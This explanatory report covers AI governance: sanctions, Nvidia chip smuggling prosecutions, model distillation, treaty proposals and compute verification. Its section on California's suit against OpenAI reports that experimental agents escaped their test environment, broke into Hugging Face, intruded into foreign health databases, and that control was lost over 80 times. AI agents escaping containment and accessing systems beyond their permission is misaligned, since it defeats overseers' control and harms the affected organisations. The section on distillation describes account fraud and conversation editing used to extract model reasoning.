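| Secondary sanctions | The same Act, and special laws such as one of 2017 on Russian arms sales | A bank or company in a third country loses access to American finance or trade for dealing with the main target |
| China's countermeasures | The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, the Export Control Law and the "unreliable entity list" | Frozen assets, visa bans, and bans on trading with or investing in China |

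For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. A foreign government should therefore expect the European fine to influence such a company more, provided that the EU is willing to impose it.

Secondary sanctions reach furthest. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to impose them on foreign banks that handled payments supporting Russia's arms industry, and within months many Chinese banks were delaying or refusing payments from Russia. This made the sanctions on Russia harder to evade, but it also meant that the US government was deciding which customers Chinese banks could serve in a trade that was legal in China.

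China's 2021 law is a partial response to such pressure. It forbids organisations in China to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. A European bank in Shanghai may therefore have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing access to dollars. China also retaliates directly. On 5 August 2026 it tightened export controls on drones and their key components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Printers have little to do with AI, and although such retaliation shows that China can hurt American companies, it doesn't help settle which conduct was wrong.

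### From detection to removal

The case over servers from Super Micro Computer, an American company whose co-founder is among the accused, shows how slow criminal sanctions can be. Prosecutors say that three men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million of them on to China (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. Most of the details below come from EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

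1. **Detection.** In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors had counted dummies, because the real servers were already in China.
2. **Attribution.** Investigators had to connect the missing servers to particular people. Prosecutors say that a recording from December 2025 shows Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, helping to switch serial-number labels with the aid of a hair dryer. Commerce Department officials were due to inspect the servers the next day.
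3. **Legal decision.** Prosecutors charged Sun, the co-founder Wally Liaw and a former manager, Steven Chang, in March 2026. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is at large in Taiwan.
4. **Penalty.** A judge is due to sentence Sun in September 2027.
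5. **Appeal.** If a jury convicts Liaw, he can ask a higher court to review the trial.
6. **Removal.** A prison sentence ends on a known date, but someone has to decide to release frozen property. Two of Sun's bank accounts are currently frozen.

The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, so almost four years will have passed before the first defendant is sentenced. Viviani reported on 8 December 2026 (*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*) that a new indictment adds to the case the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radars.

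The Entity List is much faster because it involves no court. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a foreign company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. The company can ask the committee to remove it, but removal takes a unanimous vote, and the company can't appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department. Much of the evidence stays secret, so the company's government may never learn what the company did wrong.

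European fines under the AI Act fall between these two. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. The EU's top court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Chinese and French developers would have the same rights.

### Results of the smuggling cases

American prosecutors had five cases against 14 defendants by the start of December 2026. A court excluded key evidence in one of them, which is some sign that judges are not simply approving what the government wants.

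| Case | What prosecutors say happened | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips exported or nearly exported | The owner, Alan Hao Hsu, and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A supposed estate agency received $3.89 million from China for chips | One man has pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro servers | $510 million of servers reached China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man at large |
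| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Over $300 million of servers went through Malaysia and Singapore | Police arrested the owner, Greg Lui, in October 2026 |

*Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reports the newest outcome, the Tampa plea. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* covers the Houston pleas. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. A case in Taipei or Singapore helps the United States more than one in Houston, because it shows that a partner will enforce export controls even when this hurts its own traders.

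Nobody knows what share of the smuggling these cases represent. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 each, the $160 million of chips in the Houston case would amount to 6,400 chips, or less than 5% of that middle estimate.

### When evasion pays

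The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person who weighs up a crime compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a broker can earn $10 million by smuggling chips and would face a total penalty of $30 million. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the broker can expect to make 10 − 30*p* million dollars. Smuggling pays unless *p* is above one third:

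10 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.33

American law can make the penalty for a violation larger than the gain from it. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. If a court also confiscated the gain, the total could reach three times what the company had made.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Expected profit | Penalty needed to make smuggling unprofitable |
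|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15 million | −$5 million | More than $20 million |
| 33% | $10 million | About zero | More than $30 million |
| 10% | $3 million | $7 million | More than $100 million |
| 5% | $1.5 million | $8.5 million | More than $200 million |
| 1% | $0.3 million | $9.7 million | More than $1 billion |

If violators had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be 20 times their gain to deter them. A court can impose such a penalty but may not be able to collect it. For example, the US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

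Prison is harder to avoid through a shell company, but actual sentences can be far below the maximum. A Washington state resident who conspired to evade export rules on Russia got 18 months, according to Law360's *Wash. Resident Gets 18 Months For Russia Export Conspiracy*. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Hiring more inspectors would therefore probably deter more smuggling than raising the maximum sentence.

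Better records can raise the odds sharply. Suppose that the broker splits the job into 20 shipments and investigators have a 5% chance of spotting each one. If a single discovery lets them trace the others, for example through a chip register, the chance that they catch the broker is 64%:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The sum also leaves out the buyer. The chips may be worth far more to a Chinese developer than the broker's margin, and no American court can imprison the developer's managers while they stay in China. The Entity List is meant for such companies, but its effect is uncertain. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. The company has since released several leading open models, including GLM-5.2, though it might have done even better without the listing.

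### Copying by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Developers often lawfully distill their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competitor, and they accuse several Chinese companies of doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

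Distillation matters to export controls because a developer with fewer chips can avoid some of the work by training on the outputs of a rival's model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that the practice could undercut American chip restrictions.

The US government had threatened AI sanctions by late July, when China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). By mid-October, however, it had neither put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Companies acted sooner, with Anthropic stopping users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that helps them extract the model's reasoning, and separating its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

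The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that by late November both the US government and American AI companies were tightening Chinese developers' access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. That estimate concerns the chip rule, which applies whether or not a company has copied anything, so a Chinese developer that stopped distilling would not get its chips back.

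A penalty for distillation itself would be difficult to impose because distillation is hard to prove and existing law may not cover it. A company's logs show what an account asked, but not who was behind a chain of resellers or whether anyone trained a model on the answers. Breaking a website's terms is usually a matter for a civil court, and copyright may not protect text that a machine wrote. An American law that took effect in 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal important trade secrets, but the government would have to argue that answers on sale to the public are secret.

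A narrower rule against fake accounts would be easier to defend because it could apply to everyone, including an American start-up that copied OpenAI. A Chinese company accused of breaking it would also know exactly what to stop doing.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The lawsuit is the clearest recent example of an American government trying to punish a leading American AI company for losing control of its models.

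The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in an environment they could escape from. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

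Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to users. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

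The size of a penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the penalty for eighty losses of control would be at most $200,000, but it could be up to $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted more than 200,000 misleading communications. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might still matter more than the penalty.

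The suit is already useful to foreign governments because it puts the figure of 80 incidents on the public record and mentions intrusions into foreign government databases that hold health information. A government racing to develop AI would have had little reason to publish either. But Bonta answers to California's voters, and Chinese officials know that he doesn't represent the federal government. They would learn more about national policy from a similar case brought by the Justice Department.

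Suits like this could also discourage companies from reporting incidents, since OpenAI announced the break-in itself and other developers may say less if disclosure leads to court. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, though crimes and accidents are excluded. An AI law could likewise reduce fines for incidents that developers report promptly and raise them for incidents they hide. Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas fits that approach because it concerns what OpenAI has withheld.

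### Do sanctions change what governments do?

The best-known study of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. In the third edition, 70 of 204 cases (34%) succeeded.

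The success rate depends on what the sanctions demand. Sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those aimed at stopping a military adventure. By analogy, sanctions might persuade a government to release a detained engineer or admit an inspector, but they would be much less likely to make it give up frontier AI.

Robert Pape thought even a one-third success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study and accepted five, or about 4% of all cases. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others and that the target had never conceded in eight. Six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that the original study had measured whether sanctions contributed to a result, whereas Pape required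 them to have achieved it alone. That difference explains much of the gap between 34% and 4%.

Both counts are biased because they concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed. Suppose a government threatens 100 others. Forty give way at once, and it sanctions the remaining 60, of whom 12 give way. A study of the imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 20%, although the policy worked in 52 cases. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that those usually brought larger concessions. Using a later data set of 1,412 threats and sanctions between 1945 and 2005, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found that sanctions by several states worked more often than those by one, contrary to earlier studies.

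This research supports publishing a penalty in the hope of never using it. It is less encouraging about sanctions between the United States and China. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that governments are most eager to sanction their adversaries, but that adversaries are also the least likely to yield, because they expect more disputes and fear that giving way now will weaken them later. An American threat of sanctions would probably work better on South Korea or the Netherlands than on China.

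### Sanctions that a rival could live with

A sanction damages trust less when the target could have foreseen it and knows how to end it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that it would blacklist foreign companies if their governments kept preventing inspections of how they used American goods. China then allowed more inspections. In August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organisations from its "unverified list", the step before the Entity List, and China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision. The removals came days before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing, so diplomacy probably helped, but the Chinese companies also had a published condition that they could meet.

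The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE was more confusing. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE because it had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. Trump then announced that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business, and in July the department lifted the ban. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted American-approved compliance monitors. Those conditions were sensible, but Trump's intervention gave Beijing reason to think that it could bargain over American penalties at the next summit.

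American policy on chips has also been hard to follow. The plea prosecutors announced in December 2025 covered H100 and H200 chips, and Trump said the same day that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. CyberScoop pointed out that his Justice Department was still prosecuting people for selling the same technologies. Exporting chips without a licence can remain a crime after licences become available, but a government makes its security argument less believable when it calls a chip too dangerous to export and then offers to allow its sale.

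The target of a sanction should also see enough of the evidence to answer it. In 2008 the EU's top court struck down an asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a United Nations terrorism list, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list, and the Council removed Kadi in 2012. In an AI case, a government could show server logs to a neutral laboratory and let the laboratory publish a conclusion, without revealing the government's intelligence methods to the accused country.

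Penalties should fit the offence. When the World Trade Organization authorises a country to retaliate, its arbitrators limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the country lost. An AI company that files a report three days late should pay a fine, while one that repeatedly conceals dangerous incidents might lose its licence. If a government would only fine a domestic company for an offence, it should not blacklist a foreign one for the same thing.

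### Keeping the channel out of disputes

Some sanctions have interfered directly with confidence-building. In 2018 the United States sanctioned a Chinese general, Li Shangfu, for his department's purchases of Russian fighter jets and missiles. Li became defence minister in March 2023, and that June he declined to meet the American defence secretary in Singapore. American officials said the sanctions did not prevent a meeting, but China wanted them lifted first.

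China has also cancelled the meetings themselves as a punishment. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing called off that year's talks under the maritime safety agreement, and the navies didn't resume them until April 2024. For about 20 months, when dangerous encounters were more likely, the two sides had one fewer way to discuss them.

In 1980, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, but the American and Soviet navies kept meeting under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The meetings were useful because they didn't depend on either government approving of the other.

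Those who would link sanctions to CBMs argue that a promise means little without a penalty for breaking it. If a government used the planned AI incident channel to pass off an attack as an accident, it would be odd for the other government to do nothing. But it could punish the attack without closing the channel. It could also promise not to use a warning as evidence for sanctions, while remaining free to act on anything it discovered elsewhere. Without such a promise, officials who had just learned of a runaway model would have to ask their lawyers what penalties a warning might bring, and the delay could do more harm than giving up the evidence.

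The United States has made it hard to separate the exchange of information from sanctions, because the Treasury leads the AI talks with China, administers American asset freezes and helped write the rule on renting chips. A Chinese official who reports an incident to the Treasury might reasonably wonder whether the staff who handle sanctions will read the report. Technical staff at an agency with no role in sanctions could run the daily exchange, while the Treasury keeps leading the negotiations.

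## How treaties compare

Governments can require incident reports, track chips and audit AI companies without a treaty, but a treaty could add four things:

- **Legal obligation.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a government cannot use its own country's law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.
- **Agreed verification.** The parties settle in advance what inspectors may see, so that a request to visit a data centre is routine and not an accusation.
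- **A procedure for disputes.** The parties can agree to take disagreements to a committee, arbitrators or a court.
- **Some protection against a change of government.** A new president inherits the country's treaties and has to follow their rules for leaving.

In the United States, a treaty offers weak protection against a change of government. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice. Only Congress can repeal a statute, so an AI law might last longer than US participation in an AI treaty.

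### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. It opened this convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. Parties must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but may choose how. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

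The convention's exemptions cover most of what would worry a rival government. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that a company keeps in its own laboratory would therefore mostly fall outside it.

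The convention has no inspectors. Each party reports on its own conduct within two years of joining and periodically after that. It also names an independent national body to oversee compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

The convention was not yet in force in October 2026, according to the latest record found, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This Dutch government database entry lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. If four more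 signatories, including three members, ratified it before the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The EU had an advantage over the other signatories because it already had a suitable law, the AI Act. It declared that it would use it to carry out its duties regarding companies.

### Proposals to limit frontier AI

Campaigners and researchers have proposed much stricter treaties. ControlAI, a London campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan begins with a 20-year ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Countries would also prohibit AI that improves other AI, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose behaviour their developers cannot predict and keep within limits. Developers would need licences for large models.

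*A Narrow Path* would rely mainly on national regulators, who could stop a training run, revoke a licence or prosecute managers. A treaty would commit other countries to the same rules. Later phases would add international institutions and a joint project to develop advanced AI safely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies more on the treaty itself. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". They would also have to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' "reasonable measures" to stop countries outside the agreement from developing it. The draft goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because its drafters think that a single escape anywhere could be fatal.

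The treaty's promise to take "reasonable measures" regarding non-members would reassure members but could alarm other countries. If the United States signed and China did not, Chinese officials would want to know whether those measures included sabotage. Until both countries joined, the treaty could therefore worsen the security dilemma it was meant to end.

A treaty also needs a way to end or relax its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, then raise the cap in steps as the risks fall. He looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with how a single country could leave.

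Finke recommends limiting development for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing safely. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the whole period preparing to race. If the treaty had no exit clause, the law of treaties would generally let a party leave only if all parties consented or had meant to allow withdrawal, so governments might refuse to sign.

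Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal in an emergency. He reasons that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the remaining parties would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. About 72% of the 86 agreements in one study had longer notice periods. Under Finke's proposal, a new government hostile to the treaty could leave it as little as four months after taking office.

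### Checking a limit on training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight treaty proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips.

They think that inspectors could already manage the monitored chips. Cameras, power meters and network measurements would show what a data centre was doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, they could shut the site down. New chips are also manageable because few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

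Hidden chips are the weak point. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributes 1.1 million to China without naming an owner.

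The problem grows as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and the number falls by two-thirds each year.

| | Chips needed | Could satellites reliably find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | Yes |
| After one year | 33,000 | Yes |
| After two years | 11,000 | Barely |
| After three years | 3,700 | No |

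The superintelligence draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger, so the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence services. Yet two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined contain no measure for finding hidden chips.

A treaty could slow the fall in the computing power needed for training by restricting research into more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how software could compare the methods used on monitored chips with a list of known ones, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. If the treaty limited the use of AI-written text in training, inspectors could also test training data for it. Neither check would cover a small secret data centre, where a violator could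 develop a new method and use it.

Secrecy is the other obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. If Chatham House is right, political opposition would block inspections even where they are technically feasible.

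Some engineers are trying to design checks that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would record the traffic in a form that both sides trust, so that they could check it later. The design is still only an outline.

Practical questions have had less attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, noted that researchers had yet to examine many of them in detail. Koopmanschap and Barten also left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A government that wanted to sign a treaty next year would still have to settle who employs the inspectors and what happens if a company refuses to let them in.

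### Two agreements on the same armies

Europe has tried a CBM and a treaty side by side. The Vienna Document and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) both date from 1990 and covered much the same armies.

| | Vienna Document, 2011 version | CFE treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal status** | Politically binding only | Binding in international law |
| **Members** | All 57 OSCE countries | 22 at first, later 30 |
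| **Limits on weapons** | None | Each bloc could have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft, with further limits on armoured vehicles and attack helicopters |
| **Information** | Yearly data on forces and budgets, and 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops | Yearly data on the number and location of the limited weapons |
| **Checks** | Each country must accept up to three inspections a year, plus some visits to military units | A larger programme of inspections, including of weapons being destroyed |
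| **Leaving** | No formal procedure | 150 days' notice |

Unlike the Vienna Document, the CFE treaty required arms cuts. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons, and inspectors watched much of the work.

Russia found ways around the Vienna Document, which requires a country to invite observers once an exercise involves 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, while some Western governments estimated several times as many. Russia also held large exercises at short notice, which the document exempts from advance notification if the troops themselves get no warning.

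Russia was more open about abandoning the treaty. NATO countries had refused to ratify a revised version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty did not provide for suspension. It stopped carrying out the treaty but legally remained a party for almost 16 years, giving formal notice only in 2023 and leaving that November. NATO's members then suspended the treaty too.

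The Vienna Document lets any member ask another to explain unusual military activity and expect an answer within 48 hours. About two weeks before the full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022, Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops massing near Ukraine's borders. Russia did not answer, so Ukraine called a meeting of all the members, which Russia did not attend.

The request did not slow the invasion, but Russia's silence was informative. A government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it, and the deadline made Russia's refusal obvious to every other member. Belarus's cooperation was less informative. The country agreed to let a Ukrainian attaché visit the exercise it was holding with Russia, but Russian troops then invaded Ukraine from Belarus as well.

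Neither agreement could restrain a government that had decided on war, and the binding one did not keep Russia's cooperation any longer than the other did. For AI, the need for a treaty depends on the aim. Governments would not need one to use a 48-hour right to ask about unusual activity, such as a sudden wave of intrusions by AI agents. But they are unlikely to give up something as valuable as computing power without binding limits and inspections.

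Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the OSCE's members will extend the document to AI while the war in Ukraine continues. He suggests that smaller groups of countries borrow parts of it, starting with those on military budgets, doctrine and equipment deployments. A country that sees AI-guided drones on its border will care more about why they are there than how well their software works. He also points out that the OSCE agreed on 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, during which time Russia annexed Crimea.

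### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no verification system. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Its members tried to make up for this with confidence-building measures (CBMs), reports they have been meant to file every year since 1987. Only about half filed them in the early 2020s, up from roughly four in ten a decade earlier. Nobody routinely checks the reports, and some governments do not publish theirs.

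A missing report under the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to interpret because many of the countries that file nothing have small health ministries and little or no biological industry. An AI treaty could avoid some of this confusion by requiring reports only from countries with large data centres or frontier developers. If only ten countries had to report, the others would notice when one did not.

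Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials doubted that inspectors would catch a determined cheat and worried that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies would raise the same objections, with some justification, because a stolen model file can be used immediately.

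### One promise in three forms

If several governments wanted to hear about any serious AI incident within 72 hours, they could arrange this through national law, a CBM or a treaty.

Under the national-law approach, each country orders its AI companies to report to a regulator within 72 hours, as New York will from January 2027. The regulator can fine a company that doesn't report, but does not have to tell anyone abroad.

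Under the confidence-building measure (CBM), governments promise to warn one another of incidents within 72 hours. They can start as soon as officials have exchanged telephone numbers, but a government cannot report an incident that its own companies have hidden from it.

Under a treaty, governments accept a legal duty to warn one another of incidents and to pass the laws that make this possible. They also agree on what counts as an incident and who settles disputes about it.

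The treaty would have to specify when the 72 hours begin. If a company has 72 hours to tell its government and the government then has 72 hours to tell the other governments, the warning may take six days. If the deadline is 72 hours from discovery, the treaty could give companies 48 hours and governments 24.

| | National law | CBM | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of adoption** | Usually one to three years | Weeks or months | Usually several years, but sometimes months after a disaster |
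| **Membership** | One country, plus foreign companies that operate there | Any governments that agree, even if there are only two | Only countries that ratify |
| **Checking** | Regulators and courts can demand a company's records | Usually none, beyond what the other side notices for itself | Whatever the parties accept, from written reports to inspections |
| **Cost of breach** | Fines or a lost licence for the company | Lost trust | Lost trust, legal claims and any penalties in the text |
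| **Durability** | Until lawmakers repeal it or officials stop enforcing it | Until a government loses interest | Until a party withdraws, often after a few months' notice, or simply stops complying |

The World Health Organization (WHO) already has a binding rule much like this. Under the International Health Regulations, governments have 48 hours to assess an urgent outbreak and, if it may be an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify the WHO. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the local health commission's website. They asked China about it the next day and received a reply on 3 January. The WHO could not fine China for the delay. The episode suggests that a legal deadline does not guarantee prompt notification, though the regulations did give the WHO a clear right to ask.

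The response to Chernobyl shows that governments can agree quickly when they want to. The Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion of 26 April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which entered into force a month after its adoption.

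### When a treaty fails at home

Because treaties bind states but companies train the models, each government has to turn its commitments into rules that companies will obey. This can fail even if the leaders who signed the treaty intended to comply.

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the ruling unless Congress passed a law allowing it. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. If Congress passed no law to implement an AI treaty, the federal government could similarly be unable to stop a training run.

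In China, the difficulty is more likely to come from local officials who benefit from ignoring violations, because a successful AI company brings them growth and prestige. When Beijing ordered cities to cut air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors. Results improved after the central government sent inspection teams. An AI treaty would need similar central inspections, because officials who want their city to become an AI hub can't be relied on to judge its best-known company impartially.

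*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators that are independent of political decisions. No Chinese regulator is independent of the Communist Party, so a treaty that required this would either exclude China or encourage it to claim falsely that its regulators are independent. China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic test. Its regulators also answer to the Party, but they employ competent engineers, and international inspectors visit some of the plants. The parties to an AI treaty could check whether a regulator finds violations and acts on them, whatever its place in the government. Jurisdictional certification would involve much the same test.

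Companies would also look for gaps in a treaty. If it limited the size of each training run, a developer could train several models just below the limit and then combine them. A national regulator can close such a gap with a new rule in weeks, but amending a treaty may require the consent of every party, as it does under the Council of Europe convention. Negotiators could avoid this delay by stating the aim in the treaty and letting a committee set the technical limits.

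### What the leaders said in November 2026

The American and Chinese leaders described different approaches to AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports.

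Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation of AI. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at APEC summit in China") uses "globalist". Opposition to "globalist" regulation would rule out a treaty but leave room for American law, whereas opposition to "robust" regulation would threaten both. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also took the remark to be about global rules. On either wording, Trump will not negotiate a treaty to limit frontier AI soon.

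EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Trump's remarks with Xi's call in Shenzhen for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety. Xi's position is more favorable to a treaty, but he did not offer one, and he did not say what China would limit or whom it would let in to check.

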